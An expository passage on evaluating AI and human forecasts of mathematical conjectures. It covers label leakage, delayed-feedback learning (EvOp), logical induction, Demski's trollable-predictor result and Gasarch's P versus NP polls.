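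More labels would not fix this, because they reduce random error but not leakage. The predictor's penalty on a single conjecture has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so with seven clean, unrelated labels the standard error of the average score is 0.17/√7, or a little under 0.07. If leakage in mathematics is as large as it was on Metaculus, even thousands of retrodictions would measure the score no more accurately than those seven labels. A tester who knew the amount of leakage could subtract it, but it varied widely between subjects and between models. Leakage also would not bias a comparison between two models that leak equally, though the reasoning models in the study leaked more than the others.

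Seven labels are too few for most purposes. A tester would need about 38 to distinguish the skilled predictor from the one that always predicts 70% by two standard errors. Tracking 1,000 open conjectures would yield that many labels in almost four years if conjectures were settled at the historical rate of 1% a year, or in about six months at the early 2026 rate of 8% a year.

The higher rate therefore makes waiting much more attractive than it used to be, but retrodiction is still the only practical test for conjectures that stay open for decades.

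## Can a predictor learn when its labels arrive ever later?

A predictor that waits for real labels must keep forecasting while most of its earlier forecasts are ungraded. The waits may also grow, because mathematicians tend to settle the easier conjectures first. Most theories of learning from late labels assume a fixed limit on the delay. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) studied learning without that limit in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*.

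The problem was posed for computations rather than conjectures. A learner might observe many small runs of a physics simulation and then have to predict where a ball ends up in a run too large to carry out yet. By the time a computer can finish that run, the learner is predicting even larger ones.

### Outcomes, observations and regret

The model has three parts:

- Outcomes $x_1, x_2, \ldots$ arise one after another. For conjectures, $x_n$ would be 1 if the $n$th conjecture is true and 0 if it is false.
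- At each step, an observation reveals any finite number of outcomes, possibly none. Some outcomes may never come to light.
- A forecaster is a rule that turns the observations so far into a prediction of the next outcome. It may abstain, so one forecaster could predict only conjectures in topology.

Each prediction receives a penalty, such as the Brier score. A forecaster's regret after $n$ predictions is its total penalty minus the total penalty of the best forecaster on some list. With Brier scores, a forecaster that predicted $p_1, \ldots, p_n$ has regret

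$$R_n = \sum_{i=1}^n (p_i - x_i)^2 \;-\; \min_g \sum_{i=1}^n (g_i - x_i)^2,$$

where $g$ runs over the forecasters on the list and $g_i$ is the prediction that $g$ made for $x_i$.

The usual goal is for the average regret, $R_n/n$, to shrink to zero. The learner then does about as well per prediction as the best forecaster on the list, without knowing in advance which one that is. Standard algorithms achieve this when labels arrive immediately, but no algorithm can always achieve it when delays can grow without limit.

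### A coin that must be predicted a thousand times

The proof uses fair coins. The learner predicts the first coin once before seeing it, the second 10 times, the third 100 times, and the $k$th $10^{k-1}$ times. Nothing it has seen helps predict the current coin, so the right forecast is always 50%.

Suppose that the first four coins land heads, tails, tails, heads. These are the total Brier penalties of three forecasters:

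| After coin | Always 50% | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (heads) | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 (tails) | 2.75 | 10 | 1 |
| 3 (tails) | 27.75 | 110 | 1 |
| 4 (heads) | 277.75 | 110 | 1,001 |

The correct forecaster never has the lowest average penalty. Each coin accounts for at least nine tenths of all the predictions so far, so whichever gambler guessed it right has an average penalty of at most 0.1, while the correct forecaster's average is always 0.25. A learner that copied the current leader would always copy a gambler, and its expected penalty on each new coin would be 0.5 per prediction, twice the correct forecaster's.

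A cleverer learner would have the same problem. If it gives heads a probability of 50% or less on a coin that lands heads, its average regret relative to "always heads" is more than 0.12 when that coin is revealed. The same is true with heads and tails swapped. To avoid this, the learner would have to favor the correct outcome on every coin before seeing any of them.

### Do conjectures behave like repeated coins?

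Some conjectures can only be settled together. Computer scientists have shown that thousands of problems are NP-complete, such as deciding whether a route through a set of cities can be shorter than a given length. A fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for all. The conjectures that each problem has no fast method are therefore all true or all false, and a proof that P differs from NP would label thousands of them at once. Similarly, a dataset that listed the Jacobian conjecture separately for each number of variables from 3 to 102 would have received a hundred labels from the one polynomial map that disproved it.

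More often the dependence is partial. Two conjectures may both seem to need the same missing technique, though either could turn out differently from the other. Peter Bala's conjectures about powers of primes, ten of which AI models proved with similar methods, are probably like this. If the prediction errors on every pair of conjectures have correlation $r$, the average over $n$ labels is as informative as the average over

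$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}$$

unrelated ones. At $r = 1$, a hundred labels count as one. At $r = 0.1$ they count as about nine, and no number of labels would ever count as more than ten.

Correlation between labels raises the number needed to distinguish the skilled predictor from the one that always answers 70%. About 38 labels are enough if they are unrelated, but a correlation of 0.02 raises that to about 155, and at 0.1 no number would be enough. The true correlation for conjectures seems to be unknown.

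A tester who knew which conjectures were related could count each group once. But mathematicians often don't discover that two problems are related until someone solves both.

Another possible fix is to give later predictions less weight. If the $n$th prediction has weight proportional to $1/n$, every coin in the example has about the same total weight, because the sum of $1/n$ over each batch is about $\ln 10$. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that this works only for that pattern of delays. If the $k$th coin repeats $10^{10^k}$ times, each coin's total weight is again about ten times the previous coin's, and the gamblers are ahead again.

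### How fast can delays grow?

A predictor can sometimes learn even when delays keep growing. *Online Sequential Decision-Making with Unknown Delays* (Wu, Huang and Liu, 2024) reviews algorithms whose total regret after $T$ predictions is at most a constant times $\sqrt{D_T}$, where $D_T$ is the sum of all the delays, measured in predictions. It also proves bounds for a wider class of algorithms, including ones that put weights on a list of options, as a learner might do with forecasters.

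If the delay for the $n$th prediction is about $\sqrt{n}$, then $D_T$ grows like $T^{1.5}$ and the bound on average regret shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so the learner succeeds, though slowly. In the coin example, $\sqrt{D_T}$ is about $0.64\,T$ at the end of each batch, so the bound never shrinks. Roughly, the bound approaches zero only if the average delay becomes small compared with the number of predictions made so far.

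For conjectures, this has an odd consequence. Suppose the average lag from prediction to settlement is $L$ years and the predictor has been working for $Y$ years. Predicting twice as many conjectures per year doubles $T$, but it also doubles every delay, because twice as many predictions now fit into each wait. The bound on average regret is a constant times

$$\sqrt{L/Y},$$

however many conjectures the predictor handles. With an average lag of 100 years, the square root falls to 0.1 only after 10,000 years. The bound is this pessimistic because it allows for the worst case, in which all the labels that arrive within one lag are copies of a single coin.

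### How EvOp finds the right forecaster

In the coin example, "always 50%" is the best forecaster even though its regret is high. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues propose, EvOp, identifies it by ignoring most of the labels:

1. Take two forecasters, A and B, and find the first outcome that both predict and on which they differ by more than a chosen amount.
2. Wait until the label for that outcome arrives. Ignore all other labels in the meantime.
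3. Find the next outcome on which A and B differ, starting from the predictions they make after that label arrived, and repeat.
4. Add up A's penalties minus B's on the selected outcomes, with a small allowance in A's favor each time. A low total is good for A.
5. Do this for every pair and several sizes of disagreement. Give each forecaster its worst total against any rival, and copy the one whose worst total is lowest.

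(The full version also adds handicaps that depend on a forecaster's place on the list, so that only finitely many comparisons matter at any moment.)

In the coin example, each pair of forecasters is now compared once per coin instead of $10^{k-1}$ times, so the gambler can no longer recover all its losses with one lucky guess. Against "always heads", the 50% forecaster loses by 0.25 when the coin lands heads and wins by 0.75 when it lands tails, an average gain of 0.25 per coin. After 16 coins its expected lead is 4, with a standard deviation of 2.

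The waiting rule works even when the outcomes are related. Suppose conjectures A and B are equivalent, but nobody knows this yet, and the best forecast for each is 50%. A forecaster who predicts both today will make the same error twice. One who predicts B after A is settled, and has learned of the equivalence by then, will answer 0% or 100% and make no error on B. In general, if a forecast makes the best use of everything known so far, its average error given all the earlier labels is zero, so errors on successive selected outcomes are uncorrelated.

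### What EvOp guarantees

The theorem is that if some forecaster on the list is optimal on a set of outcomes, the difference between EvOp's penalty and that forecaster's penalty shrinks to zero on that set. A forecaster is optimal if it makes the prediction with the lowest expected penalty given the observations so far, and if, with probability 1, everything it predicts is eventually revealed.

The proof shows that an optimal forecaster's worst total stays below some limit, because a rival's chance of ever gaining a large lead over it falls exponentially with the size of the lead. The allowance in step 4 makes this work by requiring a bigger lead from a rival that has been through many comparisons. If another forecaster keeps disagreeing with the optimal one by some fixed amount, its total rises without limit. So EvOp eventually chooses only among forecasters that agree with the optimal one.

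Because forecasters can abstain, this can happen separately on different subjects. A sequence of outcomes might alternate between whether certain programs ever stop and whether the $10^n$th digit of π is a 7. Nobody can predict the first kind in general, but EvOp can still learn to predict 10% on the second, if those digits are unpredictable and some forecaster on its list predicts 10%.

Both assumptions are hard to meet for conjectures. No mathematician's forecasts are optimal, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that EvOp will find the best of several imperfect forecasters. Garrabrant and colleagues leave that problem open. The second assumption requires a forecaster to abstain on every conjecture that will never be settled, so it must know which ones those are. If two forecasters disagree on such a conjecture and EvOp selects it, their comparison stops forever, even if thousands of other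 labels arrive.

EvOp is also extremely slow. If the label for the $n$th prediction arrives at step $2^n$, EvOp compares a pair of forecasters at steps 1, 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, and next at step $2^{65536}$, a number with 19,729 digits. The paper gives a general bound of this kind for a finite list of forecasters and notes that calling such bounds weak "is an understatement".

The wait is shorter for ordinary conjectures, but still impractically long. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, a contest like the one between 50% and "always heads" would need 16 comparisons of about 100 years each. Telling a correct forecast of 70% from a rival's 60% would take about 340 comparisons, or about 34,000 years at 1% and more than 4,000 at 8%. EvOp would discard nearly all the labels that arrived in the meantime. Using them all is reasonable if the conjectures are mostly unrelated, but EvOp is designed for cases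 where we can't assume that.

A more basic mismatch is that outcomes in the model are random, with true probabilities that a forecaster can get right, while a conjecture is already true or false. Garrabrant and colleagues expected their method to work on fixed sequences that look random to every forecaster with limited computing power, but knew of no satisfactory definition of such sequences.

### Prices for mathematical statements

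Later in 2016, an overlapping team addressed mathematical statements directly in *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016). They ask whether someone with limited computing power could make money by betting against a probability, rather than whether the probability is the true one. The survey *Math for AI safety* (2026) still presents this as one way to assign probabilities to statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved.

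A deductive process proves sentences over time and each day outputs a finite list of everything it has proved so far. For example, on day $n$ it could list every theorem of arithmetic with a proof of at most $n$ characters. It could also represent a community of mathematicians who add machine-checked proofs to a database.

The predictor sets a price $P_n(\phi)$ between 0 and 1 for each sentence $\phi$ on each day $n$. A share of $\phi$ is worth \$1 if $\phi$ is true and nothing if it is false, so the price acts as a probability.

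A trader is a program that computes, from the prices so far, how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day $n$ is at most some fixed power of $n$, up to a constant factor. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, because a trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above could leave no price at which buying and selling balance.

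On each day, a trader has a possible wealth for every way of marking sentences true or false that fits what the deductive process has proved so far. The trader exploits the prices if these values, over all days, have a lower limit but no upper limit. For example, suppose a share in a theorem costs 50 cents every day and the theorem's proof appears on day 100. A trader that buys one share a day could lose at most about \$50 before the proof appears, then gains 50 cents a day forever, so it exploits the prices.

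A predictor meets the logical induction criterion, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficient trader can exploit its prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, whatever order its proofs come in. Each day, their algorithm combines the trades of a growing collection of traders, each with a limited budget, and searches for prices at which the combined trades can make at most a tiny profit.

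### Learning before the proofs arrive

A logical inductor can learn even when proofs arrive later and later. Suppose an efficient program writes down one new theorem a day. The price of the $n$th theorem on day $n$ still approaches 1, however long the proofs take. Otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy one share of a theorem priced below, say, 95 cents, waiting for each proof before buying again. It would never risk more than \$1 and would gain at least 5 cents infinitely often.

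The paper compares this to G. H. Hardy's experience with Srinivasa Ramanujan, who stated results without rigorous proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy had reason to trust the next one long before he could prove it.

Like EvOp, the trader takes the precaution of waiting for one label before making the next bet. But a list of only theorems is much easier to learn than a list of true and false conjectures.

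### Unbiasedness from feedback

For mixed lists, the question is whether the prices are right on average. Take a list of sentences $\phi_1, \phi_2, \ldots$ that an efficient program can write down, each of which the axioms either prove or refute. Let $v_i$ be 1 if the axioms prove $\phi_i$ and 0 if they refute it.

A tester chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 whose sum is infinite. The weights must be computable by an efficient program, and they may depend continuously on the prices so far. For instance, the tester could use them to pick out sentences priced between 70 and 80 cents, with a gradual cutoff at each end.

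The theorem also needs a deferral function. This is a function $f$ on the positive whole numbers such that $f(n) > n$ and a program can calculate $f(n)$ in time polynomial in $f(n)$ itself. Suppose there is a strictly increasing deferral function $f$ for which

- only sentences numbered $f(1), f(2), f(3), \ldots$ have weights above zero, and
- a program can find out whether $\phi_{f(n)}$ is a theorem in time at most proportional to $f(n+1)$.

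Then

$$\frac{\sum_{i \le n} w_i\,\big(P_i(\phi_i) - v_i\big)}{\sum_{i \le n} w_i} \;\longrightarrow\; 0.$$

So if the average price of the weighted sentences settles near 75 cents, the share that are true settles near 75%. The second condition ensures that each answer arrives before the predictor has to price the next weighted sentence. If deciding the $i$th sentence takes $2^i$ steps, the tester can give weight to sentences 2, 4, 16 and 65,536, but not to all the sentences in between.

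The repeated coin shows why the theorem needs this condition. Garrabrant and colleagues build a version from the digits of π, with 1 sentence about whether one very late digit is even, 10 equivalent sentences about a later digit, 100 about another, and so on. A predictor that can't work out these digits should give each sentence a probability of 50%. But if the latest batch is true, more than 90% of all sentences so far may be true, and if the next batch is false, the share drops to at most about 10%. With equal weights, the average error swings between roughly −0.4 and +0.4 forever, even though 50% was the right probability for every sentence.

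The same batches can also stop traders from exploiting wrong prices. If the digits in question were even 60% of the time, a trader that bought every sentence at 50 cents would profit on average, but one odd digit could cost it more than it had ever earned. Since the batches keep growing, its possible losses would have no limit, so it would not count as exploiting the prices. In the proof of a related theorem, the trader avoids this by never holding more than one unsettled share in total. A trader can therefore exploit a persistent error only if it can bet on enough separate digits, knowing the earlier results each time.

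Without the condition on feedback, a weaker result still holds. The average error comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to zero. This doesn't guarantee a small error on any particular date, so a tester who graded a good predictor just after a single idea had refuted a hundred related conjectures might find it badly miscalibrated.

A tester can also spread weight across a batch instead of giving it all to one sentence. Another theorem in the paper uses weights whose total between day $n$ and day $f(n)$ never exceeds some constant, so each of a hundred related sentences could get a weight of 1/100. The theorem implies that a logical inductor does learn to price the π sentences near 50 cents, provided that no efficient method can predict the digits.

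### Irregular labels and missing ones

Conjectures are settled on no fixed schedule, but irregularity alone doesn't break the theorem. A suitable $f$ exists for any efficiently generated list of sentences that the axioms decide. Starting with one sentence, a program searches through all possible proofs until one settles it, and counts the steps. The next sentence selected is one whose position in the list is at least as large as that count. The search always ends, although the selected sentences may be extremely far apart.

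The main weakness of the theorems above is that they apply only in the limit, while every set of conjectures that anyone will ever grade is finite. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. It could therefore give arbitrary probabilities to every problem in the OpenFrontiers collection for the next thousand years and still satisfy all of these theorems.

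There is also no general formula for how long to wait. Suppose a program could calculate, for every sentence and every level below 100%, a day after which the sentence's price must stay above that level if the sentence is a theorem. Then a computer could decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking the price against these levels. If the sentence is a theorem, the search will eventually find a proof. If it isn't, its price has a limit below 100%, so the price will eventually be below some level after the day calculated for that level. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems, so no program can calculate these days.

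Unbiasedness from feedback does not apply to a sentence whose label never comes. The sentence's price still converges, and if the sentence is independent, the limit lies strictly between 0 and 1. Traders can also correct some mistakes without any labels. If a predictor gives each of the three possible answers to the plane-coloring question a 40% chance, a trader can sell one share of each for a total of \$1.20 and will have to pay out \$1 on exactly one of them. Its 20-cent profit is certain before anyone learns the answer. EvOp has no comparable way to detect that a forecaster's probabilities contradict each other.

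This kind of feedback can't replace labels. Probabilities of 10%, 10% and 80% add up to 100%, and so do 80%, 10% and 10%.

### Could provisional labels shorten the wait?

Later work on reasoners with limited computing power mostly avoids late labels. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) turns from predictions to choices and describes how such a reasoner can learn over a long series of different decision problems. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) points out that examples in this literature, including some by Joseph Halpern and Caspar Oesterheld, involve only questions that a finite calculation can answer. The games in these examples have to pay out at a fixed time.

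The 2024 paper considers bets on statements for which no such calculation exists. A provisional label, found by checking on day $t$ whether the statement holds among the numbers up to $t$, can be wrong every day. The paper's example is "There is a largest whole number", which is false but holds among the numbers up to any $t$, since $t$ is the largest of them.

The twin prime conjecture has the opposite problem. It requires a twin prime pair above every number, which is always false when only the numbers up to $t$ are considered, because no pair in that range lies above $t$. A predictor trained on these provisional labels would get a new "false" label every day and learn to call the conjecture false, even if it is true.

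## Can the order in which theorems are proved mislead a predictor?

Mathematicians keep proving theorems that bear on conjectures that are still open. The standard way for a predictor to learn from these theorems is Bayes' rule. The predictor assigns a probability to each possible combination of true and false statements, rules out the combinations that a new theorem excludes, and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to 100%. The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski showed that someone who chooses which theorems to present can push such a predictor's probability for a conjecture up or down almost at will, without presenting anything false. He calls such a person a troll and the predictor "trollable".

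### A single push

Suppose a predictor gives a conjecture $C$ an 80% chance of being true. Let $t$ be a complicated theorem of arithmetic that the predictor hasn't seen proved, and to which it gives a 40% chance whether or not $C$ is true. The troll presents a proof of "if $C$, then $t$", which is a theorem because $t$ is true regardless of $C$.

| | Before | After "if $C$, then $t$" | After $t$ as well |
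|---|---|---|---|
| $C$ true, $t$ true | 32% | 61.5% | 80% |
| $C$ true, $t$ false | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| $C$ false, $t$ true | 8% | 15.4% | 20% |
| $C$ false, $t$ false | 12% | 23.1% | 0% |
| **Total for $C$** | 80% | 61.5% | 80% |

The predictor lowers its probability for $C$ because $C$ implies $t$, to which it assigns a low probability. This is often sensible. For example, the axiom of choice implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, which says that you can cut a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Learning this might reasonably make someone doubt the axiom. But here $t$ is true, so the implication is no evidence against $C$. If the troll then proved $t$, the probability of $C$ would return to 80%. The troll therefore withholds the proof of $t$ and looks for another theorem to use in the same way.

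### Why the troll never runs out of theorems

The simplest version of the result, whose proof is mostly due to Scott Garrabrant, makes four assumptions about the predictor:

- A program can calculate each of its probabilities.
- The probabilities respect the logic of "and", "or" and "not", so a statement and its negation add up to 100%.
- No theorem has probability zero.
- When the predictor sees a theorem, it updates on the statement by Bayes' rule.

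Each push multiplies the odds of $C$ by the probability of $t$ given $C$:

$$\frac{P(C \mid C\to t)}{P(\text{not } C \mid C\to t)} = P(t \mid C)\times\frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}.$$

To halve the odds, the troll needs a theorem $t$ with $P(t \mid C) \le \tfrac12$. Suppose there were none. Then every theorem would have probability above $\tfrac12$ given $C$, and every refutable statement would have probability below $\tfrac12$, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then separate theorems from refutable statements by calculating these probabilities. But logicians have proved that no program can do this for arithmetic if it must answer for every statement. So such a $t$ exists, and the troll can find it by searching through proofs.

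After the update, the predictor still meets all four assumptions, so the troll can do the same thing again. Ten pushes lower a conjecture's probability from 80% to 0.4% or lower. The troll can raise the probability instead by using theorems of the form "if $C$ is false, then $t$".

A proof or refutation of $C$ ends the manipulation by sending the probability of $C$ to 1 or 0. But a truth predictor's score depends on its earlier forecasts, which could have been arbitrarily bad. If $C$ is independent, the troll can keep $C$'s probability swinging forever. Demski also studied predictors that update on the fact that $t$ has a proof, rather than on $t$ itself, and found that a troll can still manipulate their probabilities for a wide range of sentences.

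*Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the problem to the starting probabilities. No computable probability distribution agrees with all the consequences of a theory like arithmetic, so the predictor starts with no correct hypothesis for the evidence to favor. Logical inductors avoid this problem because they don't update a fixed distribution by Bayes' rule. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices converge whatever order the proofs come in.

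### Predicting the troll doesn't help

A theorem has little effect on a predictor that already expects it. If the predictor gives $t$ a 99.9% chance, then learning "if $C$, then $t$" barely changes the probability it assigns to $C$. So perhaps a predictor could protect itself by learning the troll's habits.

Suppose the troll uses the theorems $t_1, t_2, t_3, \ldots$ in turn. Together they multiply the odds of $C$ by

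$$P(t_1 \mid C)\times P(t_2 \mid C, t_1)\times P(t_3 \mid C, t_1, t_2)\times\cdots$$

The predictor's odds stay bounded away from zero only if these factors approach 1 quickly enough. If the $n$th factor is $1-1/(n+1)^2$, the infinite product is ½, so the troll can at most halve the odds. If it is $1-1/(n+1)$, the first 99 theorems cut the odds by a factor of 100, and the product tends to zero as more theorems are proved.

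Demski showed that no predictor of this kind can learn fast enough to keep the product above zero if the troll works through every theorem of arithmetic. If the product were above zero, the factors after some point would multiply to more than ½. Given $C$ and the theorems up to that point, the predictor would then assign every theorem a probability above 50% and every refutable statement one below 50%. That would again give a program for separating theorems from refutable statements, which is impossible.

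So the troll can have far less computing power than the predictor, and even a fixed, easily described list of theorems is enough to mislead the predictor. The predictor can avoid this by proving the theorems before the troll presents them, but then the order of its own proof search matters. Demski's main concern was that a reasoner might mislead itself in this way, without a troll.

### A prior that nobody can troll

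Sam Eisenstat found a Bayesian predictor that resists this manipulation. As Demski explains in *An Untrollable Mathematician*, it works by treating theorems as though nature were drawing them at random:

1. Give every sentence a positive weight, with all the weights adding up to 1.
2. Imagine an endless series of announcements. Draw each sentence with a probability proportional to its weight, and redraw if it contradicts the earlier ones by the logic of "and", "or" and "not" alone.
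3. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it appears somewhere in the series.
4. When someone proves a theorem, update on the fact that this sentence was the next announcement.

Suppose $C$ has a weight of 3% and its negation 1%. If no other sentences affected it, $C$ would have a 75% chance of appearing first. The troll then proves "if $C$, then $t$", where $t$ is an obscure theorem and $t$ and its negation each have a weight of 0.01%. The implication can count against $C$ only if the negation of $t$ comes up before $C$, which is unlikely, so the probability of $C$ falls only to 74.8%. A predictor of the earlier kind that gave $t$ a probability of 50% would have lowered the probability of $C$ to 60%.

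Until something rules $C$ out, it has at least a 3% chance of being the next sentence drawn, however many implications the troll adds, so its probability can't fall below 3%. Nor can it rise above 99% while the negation of $C$ is still possible. The probabilities also converge to limits that depend only on which sentences nature eventually announces, not on their order. If these sentences include every theorem of arithmetic, the limits are consistent with arithmetic.

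But one reader pointed out in a discussion that the protection is weak for most sentences, because the weights add up to 1 and only finitely many can exceed any fixed level. To guarantee that a conjecture's probability stays between 1% and 99% until someone settles it, both the conjecture and its negation need weights of at least 1%, so fewer than 50 conjectures can have that guarantee. For a benchmark of 1,000 conjectures, the weights of the conjectures and their negations would average less than 0.05%, so a troll could still push a typical conjecture close to 0% or 100%. The choice of which conjectures to protect is also arbitrary, since arithmetic has infinite families of statements that differ only in a number.

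Another weakness of the prior is that it never learns which kinds of theorems tend to be proved next. If the last thousand theorems were all about prime numbers, it still wouldn't predict that the next one will be.

### Evidence that someone has selected

The Alignment Forum defines *filtered evidence* as evidence that someone selected because it supports or opposes a hypothesis. *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (Yudkowsky, 2007) gives the example of a salesman selling a box that may contain a diamond. He must tell the truth, but he can leave out whatever he likes. If he mentions that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds, should the buyer become more confident that there is a diamond inside?

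The usual answer is to update on the salesman's choice to mention the stamp, as well as on the stamp itself. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias ten times and shows you five of the results, all heads. If you think they chose at random which flips to show, Laplace's rule gives the next flip a 6/7 chance of heads, or 86%. If you know that they show every head and hide every tail, the other five flips were tails, and the same rule gives 50%.

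In the same way, a predictor could try to learn why it is being shown certain theorems. In *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, Demski argues that no computable Bayesian can do this in full generality. His argument involves a listener who assigns probability 1 to anything a speaker claims, and who considers every program that might be producing the claims. Suppose the speaker is following a program that will eventually list all the theorems of arithmetic and nothing else. As the program's predictions keep coming true, the listener's confidence in it can rise above 50%, say to 60%. From then on, the listener must give every theorem a probability of at least 60%, because the listener thinks the speaker is at least that likely to claim it and trusts whatever the speaker claims. Every refutable statement gets at most 40%. Computing these probabilities would again separate the theorems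 from the refutable statements, which no program can do.

Some readers objected that the mistake is to assume the listener can work out everything the speaker will ever say, and that honesty has little to do with it. Demski replied that Bayesian probability can't express a consequence the listener hasn't worked out yet, since believing a hypothesis means already believing what it implies. He agreed that the result is better understood as an obstacle to improving Eisenstat's prior. A predictor can still model simple kinds of selection, as in the coin example.

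### Could ordinary research do the same?

Demski's result shows that a misleading order exists, but it gives no reason to think that such orders are common, and mathematicians don't choose theorems to mislead anyone.

Still, large distortions can arise without a troll. *bayes a kinda sorta masterpost* (nostalgebraist, 2017) reports a calculation for chains of statements in which each implies the next, where the predictor starts every statement at 70% and treats them as independent. After it learns the implications, the last statement in a chain of three rises to 95%, and the last in a chain of ten rises to 99.988%, because it can now be false only if all ten are. Mathematicians do prove chains like this. For example, the generalized Riemann hypothesis implies the Riemann hypothesis, which implies the Lindelöf hypothesis. A sensible reader would take the implications as a sign that the conjectures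 were never independent, and wouldn't become 99.988% sure of the last one.

P versus NP is an example where ordinary research could push a careless Bayesian in the wrong direction. Aaronson, in *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, puts the probability that P and NP are different at about 99%. Suppose a predictor starts there and considers 100 problems whose solutions a computer can quickly check. If P = NP, they all have fast algorithms. If not, the predictor gives each one an independent 10% chance of having a fast algorithm anyway. Researchers then prove, one after another, that all 100 are NP-complete, so a fast algorithm for any of them would make P equal NP. Each proof excludes the case where P and NP differ but that problem is easy, which multiplies the odds of P ≠ NP by 0.9. After all 100, the odds are

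$$99\times 0.9^{100}\approx 0.0026,$$

and the predictor is 99.7% sure that P = NP. Discovering a fast algorithm for some other problem of this kind would push it in the same direction, since such algorithms are certain to exist if P = NP. Only proofs that problems are hard could push it back, and Aaronson says that these are much harder to come by than algorithms or NP-completeness proofs.

Yet he treats the same body of research as strong evidence for P ≠ NP. Researchers have found fast algorithms for tens of thousands of problems and shown that tens of thousands of others are NP-complete. A single problem on both lists would prove that P = NP, but no one has found one, despite many near misses. One near miss is the set cover problem, which asks for the fewest available sets that together cover $n$ items. A simple fast method never uses more than about $\ln n$ times the minimum. Researchers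 have also proved that P would equal NP if a fast method could guarantee a slightly lower multiple, $0.99 \ln n$.

Aaronson considers what researchers could have found but didn't, whereas the careless predictor uses only the theorems' content. The predictor should estimate how likely researchers were to find each NP-completeness proof if P = NP and how likely they were to find it if P ≠ NP. If the two probabilities are about the same, the proof should hardly change the predictor's odds.

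Anyone who found a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem would have every reason to publish it. Fashion is therefore a poor explanation for why no such algorithm is known, although the physicist Luboš Motl dismissed the belief in P ≠ NP as fashion.

Research fashion could cause a drift like the one in the P versus NP example only if several conditions held at once. The predictor would have to learn from the statements of theorems without accounting for why people proved them. The theorems would have to favor one side, perhaps because mathematicians like to derive consequences from a popular conjecture and rarely from its negation. Most of those consequences would have to remain unproved, since proving $t$ cancels the push in the first table. The predictor would also have to keep assigning new theorems probabilities well below 1, because if it learned to predict the hundredth NP-completeness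 proof with 99.9% confidence, that proof would barely change its other predictions. Finally, labels would have to arrive too slowly to correct the error, which is plausible for conjectures that stay open for decades.

A language model might not drift in this way, because language models don't follow Bayes' rule exactly and their probabilities often contradict each other, but a tester could check. The tester would choose an open conjecture $C$ and a few dozen obscure theorems that the model doesn't recognize, then ask the model for the probability of $C$. Next, the tester would show the model "if $C$, then $t$" for each theorem $t$, with a proof that never uses $C$, and ask again. The probability shouldn't change. If it falls, the model is reacting to the statements without checking whether the proofs use $C$.

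## How well have mathematicians predicted which conjectures are true?

Mathematicians often say that they believe a conjecture, but they seldom write down how strongly, and once the answer is known, people tend to remember their predictions as more accurate than they were. William Gasarch, a computer scientist, kept a better record than most by polling his colleagues three times on whether P equals NP.

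### Three polls on P versus NP

*The P=?NP Poll* (Gasarch, 2002) reported the first round of the poll. Hemaspaandra and Gasarch reported the later rounds in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 74* (2012) and *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). Respondents answered about a year before each article came out.

| | 2002 | 2012 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 100 | 152 | 124 |
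| P ≠ NP | 61 | 126 | 109 |
| P = NP | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| Share for P ≠ NP among those who chose a side | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Expected an answer before 2100 | 62% | 53% | 66% |

In Gasarch's polls, the share of all respondents who believed P ≠ NP rose from 61% in 2002 to 88% in 2019, but the share among those who chose a side barely changed. In 2002, 30 people gave some other answer or none, and in 2019 nobody did. Gasarch had switched to an online form that offered only yes or no, and he suspects that people felt obliged to pick one. Lipton (2024), in *Guess Which Way?*, instead interprets the rise as growing confidence.

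Lipton also repeats Gasarch's figure that 99% of experts chose P ≠ NP in 2019, compared with 87% of everyone else. These percentages can't both come from counting the 124 respondents. One dissenter's share rounds to 1% only in a group of at least 67, which leaves at most 57 other people. If 13% of those chose P = NP, it would have received about eight votes in total, but it received 15. Gasarch decided for himself who counted as an expert, and he calls his percentages approximate. In 2012 he used a stricter definition and counted only respondents who had won a major prize or belonged to a national academy. Of the 21 who qualified, 17 chose P ≠ NP, two chose P = NP and two said they didn't know.

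A share of votes is also different from a probability. If every respondent had thought that P ≠ NP was 60% likely, the vote would have been unanimous.

One question in 2019 came closer to measuring how sure people were. Gasarch asked those who believed P ≠ NP what they would guess if three eminent researchers told them that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 (19%) said they would then guess P = NP. This can be sensible, because a clever algorithm could prove P = NP overnight, whereas most theorists expect a proof of P ≠ NP to take a long time. Suppose someone is 95% sure that P ≠ NP, but thinks a proof by tonight is 20 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. Hearing that the problem has been settled would then change their odds for P ≠ NP from 19:1 to 19:20, a probability of about 49%.

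A grader can also find some mistakes in the poll answers without waiting for a proof. If P = NP, then the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of problem classes built on top of NP, collapses to P. Of the ten people who believed P = NP and answered a question about the hierarchy, two contradicted themselves by saying that it doesn't collapse.

### Dates that have passed

P versus NP was still open in early December 2026, so we can score some of the predicted dates. In the first poll, 79 people answered the question about timing, and 17 expected a solution by the end of 2019. If we treat that 22% as a probability, its Brier penalty is 0.046. A constant hazard rate of 1% a year would have given 16% and a penalty of 0.027. The crowd was therefore a little too hopeful, but we can't conclude much more from one outcome. In the second poll, only two people expected a solution before 2020.

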